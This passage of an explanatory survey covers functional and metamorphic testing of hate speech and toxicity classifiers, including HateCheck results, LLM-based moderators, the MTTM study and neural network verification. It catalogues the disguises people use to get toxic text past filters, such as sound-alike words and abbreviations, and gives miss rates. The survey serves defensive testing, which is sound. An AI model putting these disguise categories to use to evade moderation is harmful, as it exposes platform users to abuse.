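Functional testing, a method from software engineering, gives a separate result for each task a program has to do, instead of one overall figure like Meta's 91% precision. Engineers list the tasks and write test inputs for each. A calculator that cannot divide fails the division test, however many additions it gets right. Testers need only the program's outputs, so they can test a commercial product without seeing its code.

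### CheckList and its three kinds of test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this idea to language software. Their method, CheckList, is a table whose rows are abilities the software needs, such as understanding negation or coping with typos. The columns are three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known answers. For example, a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral, should not label "The food is not poor" as negative.
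- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the output as it was, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect has a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its score more positive.

Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, like the rule that rain should not change a steering angle, so they work on unlabelled text. Minimum functionality tests need labels, but one template can supply many labelled sentences. For example, a template that combines one of 5 negations, one of 10 positive verbs and one of 20 nouns yields 1,000 sentences.

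Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on sentiment classifiers sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All three failed on at least 90% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Changing a place name made Google's classifier fail about a fifth of the time. A research model with 92.7% accuracy on its usual test data failed on 74% of sentences that put a few neutral words between the negation and the praise. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

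### How researchers built HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied functional testing to hate speech classifiers. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems would flag people who quote abuse to criticise it.

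The researchers kept 29 of the 59 candidate functions this work produced. They left out functions that require more context than a single English text and those where people disagree about the right answer, such as hateful humour. Of the 29, 18 concern hateful content and 11 concern harmless content that resembles it.

The harmless cases differ from hateful ones as little as possible. For example, "I love immigrants" is the harmless counterpart of "I hate immigrants." A sentence that calls a group scum is contrasted with counter-speech that quotes the sentence and calls it deeply hurtful. The suite also pairs slurs used as attacks with slurs reclaimed by the people they target. A classifier that only looks for certain words will get one side of each contrast wrong.

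The researchers wrote 3,901 cases, mostly by filling templates with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators from a trained team of ten checked each case. In 99.4% of cases, at least four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed the other 22 cases, along with every case from the same templates, which left 3,728.

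Such high agreement makes the labels trustworthy, but it also means the suite leaves out posts that people disagree on how to label. A classifier could get every case right and still handle disputed jokes or political insults badly.

### The first results

Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers in their original study. Two were versions of BERT, a general language model that they trained further on labelled tweets, about 25,000 for one version (A in the table) and 100,000 for the other (B). The other two were commercial products, Google's Perspective, which they tested in December 2020, and Two Hat's SiftNinja, which they tested a month later. They counted a case as hateful if Perspective's "identity attack" score was above 50%. The table gives the percentage of cases each classifier got right.

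| Function | Right label | BERT A | BERT B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Slurs used to attack | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Spaces added between letters | Hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
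| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Neutral mentions of a group | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All hateful cases | Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | Not hateful | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Perspective caught every direct threat, but it also flagged 96% of the sentences that negate hate and 84% of those that quote hate to condemn it. It seems to have flagged hateful phrases regardless of the words around them. SiftNinja did well on most harmless cases mainly because it flagged so little.

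Perspective classified 76.6% of all cases correctly, and the two BERT models 63.2% and 60.2%. Labelling every case hateful would have been more accurate than either BERT model, because 68.8% of the cases are hateful.

Testers can also use the templates to compare groups, since only the name of the group changes. BERT A classified 34.9% of the cases about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. BERT B did worst on cases about disabled people, getting 37.1% right. The two models share an architecture, so the difference probably comes from the tweets used to train them. Perspective got about 80% right for every group, but it flagged all 19 cases with a reclaimed anti-Black slur. Flagging such posts would penalise some of the people that a hate speech rule is meant to protect.

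### HateCheck in other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages, with 27 functions in most of them and 25 in Mandarin. It omits reclaimed slurs, and words that are slurs only in some meanings, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. It also adapts the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin script. According to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), native speakers wrote the 36,582 cases. The scores are not directly comparable with the English ones, because reclaimed slurs were among the hardest English tests.

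*SEAHateCheck* (2026) provides functional tests for hate speech detection in languages of Southeast Asia, including Vietnamese and Malay. Even models trained to detect hate speech got some functions almost entirely right and others almost entirely wrong.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that developed Perspective, will run the service until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

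The closure affects researchers as well as websites. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. The API had been free since 2017 and processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, including some from the comment sections of major publishers.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users a way to keep an older version. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study in which researchers rescored a large set of text prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. An established benchmark had used Perspective to score 37 language models, and their ranking also changed. The HateCheck results from December 2020 therefore describe only the version in use that month, and after the closure nobody will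 be able to repeat the test or score new sentences with any version. Researchers can still study Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which Hartmann and colleagues have published.

Perspective's scores were also easy to misread, because a score calibrated to match the actual chance of toxicity on one mix of posts will not match it on another. Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity on such data, or odds of 4 to 1. On a platform where only 0.7% of posts are toxic, the same score would mean odds of 4 × 0.007/0.993, or about 0.028, which is a chance of less than 3%.

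### Language models as moderators

In the forum thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, people who run online communities discuss replacing Perspective with general language models. The operator gives the model a post and asks whether it is hate speech, often including the platform's rule in the prompt. This needs no labelled training posts, and the operator can change the rule by editing the prompt.

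The best results on HateCheck are much higher than in 2020. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models from Chinese companies in September 2026. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless cases, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. Perspective's 2020 figures work out at about 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Wang and Song single out MiniMax M3.1 Flash for mistakes on cases that quote hate speech to condemn it, but it still got 84.4% of them right, compared with Perspective's 15.6%.

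But two of the four models clearly missed hate against women more often than the same hate against other groups, as BERT A had. Wang and Song measured this with the excess error of each group g:

Δ_g = average over templates of (e_g − average error for the other six groups)

Here e_g is 1 if the model gets the sentence about group g wrong and 0 if it gets it right. A template adds 1 if the model misses the sentence about women but catches the matching sentences about all six other groups. For hateful sentences about women, the average gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax missed only two such sentences, so the problem is not inevitable.

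The models also gave a reason for each label. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Thirty templates allowed a comparison between groups, either because Hy4 missed only some versions or for another reason. In 22 of them, its explanation for women treated the attack as personal or said it did not target a group, while its explanation for another group cited protected status. These explanations may not reflect how the model arrived at its labels.

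### The wording of the rule

Wang and Song tried to reduce these errors by adding HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's excess error for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition covers national origin but doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess error for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Several of Hy4's explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the list.

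Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) studied wording more systematically in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*. They collected 20 definitions, broke them into 14 elements, such as the target or a mention of implicit hate, and combined elements into new definitions. They tested three fairly small models on HateCheck. The table gives macro-F1, a score out of 100 that averages performance on hateful and harmless cases.

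| Model | No definition | HateCheck's definition | Best newly built definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Mistral | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |

A definition improved Flan-T5's performance and worsened Llama-3's, while its effect on Mistral could go either way depending on how the definition was worded. Llama-3 had the highest score in the table but still misclassified 93.75% of a group of counter-speech cases, so using a language model does not by itself prevent this error.

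The wording of the prompt can also shift the balance between over-blocking and missed hate, much as a threshold does. With no definition of hate speech in the prompt, Mistral wrongly flagged 34.8% of the harmless cases that resemble hate. A definition with an exception for merely offensive content reduced this to 23.3%, but the share of hate with disguised spellings that the model missed rose from 20.8% to 29.2%. Raising a threshold can only reduce the number of flags, but the effect of a new sentence in the prompt is hard to predict, so a platform that rewrites its policy needs to run the whole suite again.

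Details unrelated to the policy can also change the labels. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports that labels change when the prompt assigns the model a personality type. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) reports that the labels of four models sometimes flip when a post contains signs of the speaker's ethnicity. Adding such signs is an invariance test in CheckList's sense, which assumes that the label should stay the same, but sometimes it should change. A slur may be abuse from one speaker and reclaimed speech from another, so a flip is clearer evidence of a fault when the post contains no slur.

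### Different verdicts on the same sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. The systems were Perspective, dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most sentences combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, often followed by a call to action. The rest were neutral or positive.

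The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Each system has its own scale, as face recognition programs do, so these averages alone do not prove that the systems would make different decisions. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's service flags a post above about 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.629, so a score of 0.5 would mean removal with OpenAI's service but not with Mistral's.

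Other results are harder to explain by scale. OpenAI's service gave hateful sentences about "woke people" an average score of 0.42, about half the 0.81 it gave the same sentences about Christians. Mistral's averages were 0.94 and 0.97. Religion is a protected characteristic in most policies and being "woke" usually isn't, so OpenAI's lower score may reflect a narrower rule rather than a detection failure. The score at which the general language models switched from "not hateful" to "hateful" also varied with the group.

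The systems also differed on positive sentences. Most gave those without slurs an average score below 0.02, while Mistral's service and Perspective averaged around 0.1. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan more than 0.99, and OpenAI's gave them 0.03. For sentences that combined praise with a slur against Black people, Claude gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. A platform can't tell which system is wrong until it decides whether its rules prohibit praise for a racist organisation or slurs in friendly sentences.

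Newer models have since replaced these, and the sentences are artificial, so the figures do not measure moderation today. Users also could not easily find out how their own platform compares. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching thinks large platforms are highly likely to be using or considering such systems, but the platforms do not say which.

Fasching and Lelkes suggest combining several models to reduce the differences between groups, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. Wang and Song tested four models, and all four were wrong on 26 HateCheck cases. Only about 2.7 shared errors would be expected if the models' errors were independent within each function. A vote among the models would have repeated all 26 errors. But 24 of the 26 were insults or threats against individuals or unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck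 labels as not hateful. A platform that bans all personal abuse would want to remove most of them.

Another option is to send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. Wang and Song prompted the models for a confidence score and used AUC to measure how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. GLM scored 0.925 and DeepSeek 0.904, so sending their low-confidence labels to a reviewer would catch many errors. MiniMax scored 0.778, and its confidence was at least 0.9 on 84% of its errors, so most would not reach the reviewer. Confidence on errors did not differ systematically between target groups, so a confidence threshold would not close the gap for women.

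*Lost in Content Moderation*, a Weizenbaum Institute interview about an audit of commercial moderation services, recommends that providers recalibrate these services together with the affected communities. That would help with over-blocking and missed hate speech only if providers check for both in each group.

### Listed situations and real posts

Like the scenario tests for automated cars, HateCheck lists situations in advance, which is useful for rare but serious cases such as death threats, but does not record how often each one occurs. Predicting the error rate in use requires those frequencies:

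error rate in use = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

Each e is the error rate for one kind of post, which a functional test can estimate, and each w is that kind's share of all posts, which can only be estimated from a sample of real posts. In 2020, Perspective's error rates were 15.9% on neutral mentions of a group and 84.4% on posts that quoted hate to condemn it. On a website with nine neutral mentions for every such quotation, Perspective would wrongly flag 23% of these two kinds of post combined. On an anti-racism forum where the two are equally common, the same error rates would result in it wrongly flagging 50%.

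HateCheck has a much higher share of hateful content than a real platform. About 69% of its cases are hateful, compared with 0.7% of the random tweets that Tonneau and colleagues labelled. Its harmless cases are deliberately difficult, so a classifier's false positive rate on HateCheck probably overstates its rate on ordinary posts. The hateful cases are short and clear, averaging about nine words, so classifiers may miss real hate more often than they miss these cases.

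The number of cases can also give a false sense of precision. Perspective caught all 133 direct threats, and the rule of three used for Waymo's school buses would put its miss rate below 3/133, or 2.3%. But those 133 cases are 19 sentences, each repeated for seven groups. If the repeats add little information, the upper bound is closer to 15%. Both bounds also assume that the sentences are a random sample of real threats, which they are not. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness, and recommend using HateCheck alongside tests on real posts.

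Engineers testing driving systems can search the range between two tested speeds or distances, but no such scale connects one insult to another. A classifier's success on two sentences is therefore weaker evidence about a third. *xList-Hate* (2026) proposes breaking the judgement of whether text is hateful into a checklist of questions. A tester could then see which answer changed between two sentences, although this still would not show how often each kind of sentence occurs.

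### Leaked and outdated test cases

Röttger and colleagues published all of HateCheck's cases, so anyone can check the labels and repeat the tests. But the cases can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well because they were trained on the answers.

Melis and colleagues suspect that HateCheck was in Llama-3's training data, because the model scored best on the test when it was given no definition of hate speech. The evidence is weak, since Llama-3 also did best without a definition on a set of real posts, where longer instructions may have made its answers worse. The newer models that Wang and Song tested all contradicted HateCheck's labels on personal insults, so they had not memorised every answer. But training on part of the test could still have raised their scores, and nobody can rule that out without access to the training data.

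Developers can also deliberately train a model on examples that resemble the functional tests it fails, as Röttger and colleagues suggest. This may fix a real weakness, but if the new examples are too close to the test cases, a better score no longer shows that the model can handle other wordings. To check that, testers would need new sentences for the same function.

One way to prevent leaks is to keep the tests private. Fasching and Lelkes did not publish their full set of sentences, partly to avoid spreading hateful material. But this means outsiders cannot check the labels or repeat the study on a new model. When testers use a commercial service, they also have to send it every sentence, so the tests are not fully private. An independent body could hold the test and use new sentences in each round, which would limit how much a provider gains by storing old ones.

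Even a test that never leaks becomes outdated, because users invent new slurs, coded phrases and spellings. Röttger and colleagues suggest "live" datasets, for which people keep writing posts that fool current models. Melis and colleagues tested models on both HateCheck and a dataset made partly in this way. Without a definition, Mistral scored 78.6 on HateCheck and 56.1 on the other dataset, while Llama-3 scored 84.8 and 72.1. People had selected the posts in the second dataset for their difficulty, so the lower scores do not prove that the HateCheck scores were inflated, but they show how much a result can depend on the choice of test.

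Replacing old templates creates the same problem as Perspective's silent updates, since a change in the score could come from the model or from the new test. Testers can tell which by running each model on both the old and new editions. If a model still does well on the 2020 sentences but fails on new ones, its developers know that the language has changed and can update the model for the functions it now fails.

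## Metamorphic tests of commercial moderation software

HateCheck depends on people to write and label its sentences, but a metamorphic test can start from posts that a moderation system already flags. The tester changes each post in a way that leaves it just as toxic, and counts an error if the system stops flagging it. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) built such a test and ran it on products from Google, Baidu and Huawei. It cites DeepRoad, which redrew sunny roads in rain and snow, as earlier work with this method, so MTTM is a fairly direct attempt to transfer the method from driving to text.

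### From real disguises to test cases

To find out how people disguise toxic messages, Wang and colleagues had three annotators read 2,000 English and Chinese messages from existing datasets. The annotators judged 1,476 to be toxic, which here covers abuse, pornography and malicious advertising, and thought the writers of 121 of these had deliberately altered the text to get past a filter.

The researchers sorted the alterations into eleven kinds. Six affect characters, for example by inserting symbols or replacing a letter with one that looks similar. Four affect words, for example by using abbreviations, words from another language or words that sound like the original. The last kind hides the message among harmless sentences. Sound-alike words were the most common, appearing in 36.4% of the 121 messages, while one character change appeared only once.

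Each kind of change gives a metamorphic relation. For most relations, the program picks 20 words per dataset that are frequent in toxic texts but rare elsewhere, and alters them wherever they occur. It submits each altered text once. Two older attacks, which query a model repeatedly until they find a change that works, took about 73 and 605 times as long.

Wang and colleagues report an error finding rate, the share of altered texts that the system fails to flag. The highest rate for any single relation was 83.9% for Google's Perspective, which is about to close, and 82.5% for Huawei. For Baidu, it was 51% in the paper's summary but 52.2% in its results table. The table below shows some of the rates for abusive texts, in per cent. All these figures are for versions that the companies offered in or before 2023.

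| Kind of change | Google | Baidu | Huawei | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated symbols inserted | 57.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 88.9 |
| Extra letters inserted | 72.7 | 12.1 | 56.2 | 88.9 |
| Sound-alike words | 73.4 | 26.8 | 77.4 | 85.6 |
| Abbreviations | 83.9 | 22.7 | 63.4 | 88.9 |
| Harmless text around the message | 41.7 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 4.6 |

Baidu and Huawei almost never missed a text with inserted symbols. The researchers think the companies strip out unusual characters before they classify a text, and a Baidu patent describes such a step. This simple defence works whichever word the user disguises, but it doesn't catch abbreviations made of ordinary letters.

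### What the error finding rate leaves out

Google's error finding rate of 83.9% applies only to texts that its system had flagged in their original form and in which the program then altered every target word. It is not the share of all abuse that Google missed. The rates were much lower when the program altered only half of the target words.

The error finding rate excludes texts that the system missed before they were altered, which can hide a bigger problem. Baidu flagged only 280 of 1,000 unaltered spam messages, and a spammer could have sent the other 720 as they were.

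The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how much disguises matter in practice. Google missed 20% of the unaltered abusive texts. Weighting its miss rate for each kind of change by how often that change appeared among the 121 disguised messages gives an average of about 61%. If 8% of toxic messages are disguised, as in the researchers' sample, and a disguise never helps Google catch a message, then out of 1,000 toxic messages Google would miss 200 regardless and about 40 more because of the disguise, for a miss rate of 24%. The sample mixes two languages and came from existing datasets, so the true figure could be quite different, but it would have to be very different to approach 84%.

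Comparing the companies is also risky because each system had its own set of starting texts. The sizes of those sets suggest that Google's texts were in English and the other two companies' were in Chinese.

The measure also leaves out false alarms, since every text in the test is toxic. It should be reported with a false alarm rate, as should the rate at which a face recognition system accepts masks.

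### When a change alters the meaning

Altering a word in a text can turn it into a different word, whereas adding rain to a driving image does not move the road. Wang and colleagues therefore asked two annotators to rate 100 altered texts for each kind of change, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.51 for whether the text was toxic and 4.12 for whether a real user might write it that way.

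This is reassuring compared with the word-swapping attacks that Morris and colleagues checked, which scored much lower for keeping the meaning. But the questions were different, since a text can remain toxic while its meaning changes, for example if the insult now applies to someone else.

An average of 4.51 is also compatible with some bad test cases. For example, annotators could have given 88% of the texts a 5 and the other 12% a 1. If the system correctly let that 12% through, an error finding rate of 12% might include no real errors. A rate of 84% would still consist mostly of real errors, so the study's main finding holds, but its lower figures are less certain.

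Some altered words have two readings. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, point out that a violent phrase can have the same initials as an everyday Chinese word. Only the context can show which one the writer meant, and a short post may not contain enough. Understanding an altered word also depends on the reader's background. Wang and colleagues' annotators were graduates fluent in both languages who knew that they were looking for toxic content. A teenager who uses the writer's slang might understand a disguised insult faster than they did, and someone unfamiliar with the slang might not understand it at all.

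### Text in images and speech

A user can also post toxic text as an image, such as a screenshot, and then change its font, layout or background. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, studied 5,000 images from four social media platforms and found 240 in which users had deliberately disguised toxic text. They derived 21 relations from these 240 images and used the relations to test services from Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Each service missed all the images altered according to at least one of the relations. The services caught an average of 97.8% of 150 ordinary toxic images.

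The 100% figures are weak evidence about typical disguises. Seven of the 21 relations are each based on a single image. Scribbling over the text was by far the most common disguise, appearing in 46.3% of the 240 images, but Google missed only 6% of abusive texts with scribbles. Google's error finding rate for abuse averaged 56% across all 21 relations, but about 35% when weighted by how often users chose each disguise. The weighted figure may be too high or too low, because the researchers could collect only images that the platforms had not already removed.

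Some of the 21 changes may also fail to preserve the message. The researchers acknowledge that one of them makes the text hard for people to read too, and that a reader has to undo it with editing software. All five services did badly on those images, but many users would scroll past without understanding them.

In *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to speech. They collected 2,000 clips and derived 14 relations. Twelve change properties of the sound, such as speed, pitch or echo, and two change the pronunciation or rhythm. Most audio moderation services seem to transcribe the speech and then classify the transcript, so a distorted voice can cause an error even if the text classifier would have recognised the insult.

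The researchers tested five commercial services on synthetic speech. Average error finding rates ranged from 16.7% for Nextdata to 51.1% for Tencent. (The paper's summary presents these averages as maximums, but rates for single relations reached 100%.) Changing the pitch leaves the words intact, so it resembles adding rain to a driving scene more closely than changing a word does. The annotators' ratings fit this explanation, with an average toxicity score of 4.91 for the altered clips, compared with 4.51 for the altered texts and 4.46 for the images.

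### Tests of newer models

Large language models can often work out a misspelled word from its context, so they might detect disguised toxic text better than older classifiers do. Yang and colleagues tested nine of them on about 20,000 toxic Chinese texts with eight kinds of change. They measured the share of all toxic texts that each model detected, including texts it had missed in their original form, so the results also reflect any weakness in detecting unaltered text. The table gives detection rates in per cent for four of the models, with the instructions in Chinese.

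| Model | Unaltered texts | Average of the eight changes | Sound-alike characters | Traditional characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 91.8 | 70.1 | 48.6 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 72.6 | 49.0 | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1 | 59.5 | 39.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6 | 85.6 | 68.1 | 94.9 |

All four models did much worse with sound-alike characters, which suggests that they did not link characters by sound as a Chinese reader would. Writing a toxic term in traditional characters made GPT-4o more likely to flag it, so a change that preserves meaning can also improve detection. GPT-4o's average on the altered texts fell from 72.6% to 44.3% when the researchers gave the same instructions in English. Newer models released since this study may do better.

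In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested the image moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google with about 600,000 queries. They cite DeepTest and, like MTTM, count only content that a service first flagged. The services flagged between 91.2% and 98.5% of 1,000 images from a pornography dataset. The researchers then applied three fixed colour changes. One reversed 44.0% of Amazon's decisions, 8.1% of OpenAI's and 6.3% of Google's. The other two never reversed more than 4.2% of any service's decisions.

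The tests also added noise and blur to images. Because enough noise will hide anything, the altered images had to meet a minimum score for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. With the minimum set at 0.6, one type of noise reversed 45.5% of Amazon's decisions and just over 30% of those by Google and OpenAI. But the score compares the structure of two images, so it can't show whether people would still recognise what is in the picture.

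Alecci and colleagues also submitted 11,605 memes from a hateful meme benchmark to OpenAI's service, which flagged only 11.5% of them. The fixed colour changes reversed between 14% and 21% of those decisions. The low initial flagging rate may matter more to a platform than these reversals. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks for hate only in text input, so an unaltered hateful meme may get through.

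### Retraining on known disguises

Wang and colleagues also used MTTM to repair a classifier. They trained a BERT model on tweets, collected 300 altered texts that fooled it, added these to the training data and retrained it. Its error finding rates, which had ranged from 12.0% to 81.4%, fell to between 0% and 5.9%. Accuracy on the original test tweets fell slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

This is an impressive result, but the researchers retested the model only on the same kinds of change. The program had just 20 target words per dataset, and several relations always replace a word with the same alternative. The 300 examples may therefore have contained many of the altered words in the retest, and the model could have passed by memorising them.

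Retraining was less effective for images and speech. Wang and colleagues added 1,000 altered examples to the training data of an image moderation system, and its error finding rates fell to between 4% and 36%. They describe the retrained audio model's rate as nearly 0%, but it was still 40% for insults with one kind of distortion.

A better experiment would retrain the model on ten of MTTM's relations, test it on the eleventh, and repeat this until each relation had been left out once. None of the three papers reports such a test. Some protection might carry over because the relations overlap. For example, Chinese characters that look alike often sound alike. But Yang and colleagues argue that this kind of training depends on knowing all the possible changes in advance.

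The paper's own retraining experiment shows another way to get a misleadingly good result. After GPT-4o-mini was trained on only ten altered examples, its detection rates for three kinds of change rose from 51–73% to 95–99%, but the share of harmless texts it flagged also rose, from 2.7% to 30.6%. Native speakers who checked the retrained model's explanations found that it had misread the disguised text in 43% to 74% of cases, depending on the kind of change.

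The model seems to have become more likely to flag text of any kind, without learning to recognize the disguises. Such a model might well catch disguises it has never seen, but also wrongly flag harmless posts with slang, abbreviations and emoji, which are common among Chinese users. MTTM mixed its 300 examples with nearly 15,000 ordinary tweets, which may explain why its model kept its accuracy. Yang and colleagues got a better balance by putting ten examples of each kind of change in GPT-4o-mini's prompt. Detection rose to between 87% and 92%, while false positives rose only to 4.0%.

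Testers could detect this problem by altering harmless posts in the same way as toxic ones and checking that the system leaves them up. The audio study did include harmless clips in its retest. For each kind of change, the model wrongly flagged at most 5% of them before retraining and at most 10% afterwards. Most kinds of change had only about 20 harmless clips, so 10% is about two clips.

### Users who adapt

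Users of a platform can notice which disguises work and switch to them, whereas rain doesn't become more frequent when cars handle it badly. The earlier estimate, that Google missed 61% of the disguised texts it would otherwise have caught, was based on the mix of disguises people were using. If they all switched to the most effective one, the figure would rise to 84% without any change in the software.

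After retraining, the highest rate at which disguised posts got through in MTTM's test was 5.9%. That is low for a single post, but a user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5.9% chance of getting through, a user who made ten attempts would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated attempts risk suspension on a platform that suspends accounts after a few violations. A user who keeps failing also has a reason to invent a new disguise, and the 5.9% rate doesn't measure how the model would handle one.

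Language models make it easier to produce variations. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on human writing often misjudge toxic text written by a language model, and that small changes in wording can reverse their decisions. *Optimus* (2025) proposes its own toxicity classifiers and predicts that they will become less accurate as toxic language changes.

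Wang and colleagues accept that new disguises could make MTTM outdated. They suggest repeating the process by collecting recent messages, deriving new relations and retraining the model on the failures. A platform that does this should test its existing model on the new disguises before retraining it. This would show how well the previous training protected against disguises its developers had not anticipated.

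## Mathematical guarantees, from images to text

Unlike retraining a moderation model on known disguises, a robustness guarantee covers new disguises, as long as they stay within the guarantee's limit. Engineers first proved such guarantees for small networks with a few numerical inputs. Proofs for image classifiers followed, and researchers have since adapted these proofs to text.

### Exact verification of a collision avoidance network

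In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 neural networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in the speed and course of its own aircraft and of a nearby intruder, then either reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a turn.

The researchers proved several properties of these networks. For example, a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never reports it if the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that, for certain inputs, small changes don't alter the advice. A tester could try a million combinations of speed and course and still miss a bad one that lies between them, but these proofs cover every combination in the stated range.

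The difficulty comes from the network's nodes, called ReLUs. When its input is positive, a ReLU is on and passes the input along. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. If the state of every node were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve. A verification program looks for a counterexample, an input in the permitted range that leads to a forbidden output. If no on/off pattern allows one, the property is proved.

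Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden nodes, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output is the first minus the second. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is at most 1. If x is positive, only ReLU(x) is nonzero and the output is x. If x is negative, only ReLU(−x) is nonzero and the output is −(−x), which is also x. The output equals x in both cases, so it cannot exceed 1 when x is at most 1.

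Each node can be on or off, so two nodes have four patterns, and the 300 nodes in each eight-layer ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It starts from a trial solution that may break the ReLU rule at some nodes, repairs these one at a time, and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. Verifying a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

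ACAS Xu was also a convenient subject because its inputs have physical meanings. An engineer can write "the intruder is more than a certain distance away" as an inequality and say what the network should do when that condition holds. Nobody can write an inequality that describes every photograph of a pedestrian, so for images researchers usually prove the weaker result that one particular photograph keeps its label under any sufficiently small change to its pixels.

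### What current verifiers can handle

Verification tools now compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools that took part in July. The problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, but they also include a language benchmark and image classifiers such as VGG-16, whose standard version has about 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

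The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, mostly works by calculating, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each node could take if the input changed within the limit. If the lowest possible score of the right label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no change within the limit can alter the result. But these ranges can be too wide. For example, if two nodes always have the same value, between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a program that treats them separately would calculate a range of −1 to 1. When the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

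The problem list may include large networks that the tools cannot verify against useful changes. A tool scores nothing on a problem if it runs out of time, and the computation needed grows with the size of both the network and the change. In the slant test in the first section, doubling the slant limit left very few images with a proof.

Even exact proofs have a small gap, because many tools reason about real numbers while computers run networks with rounded ones. In earlier competitions, the organisers allowed a tolerance for rounding, so they could in principle have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for the same property. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues stopped applying this tolerance to the inputs, but they say borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

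Large language models have billions of parameters, and companies often keep these private. A guarantee for such a model has to come from its outputs alone.

### Randomised smoothing for images

Randomised smoothing needs only the model's outputs, because it takes a vote over the labels the model gives to many noisy copies of an image. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the model's answer on the original image.

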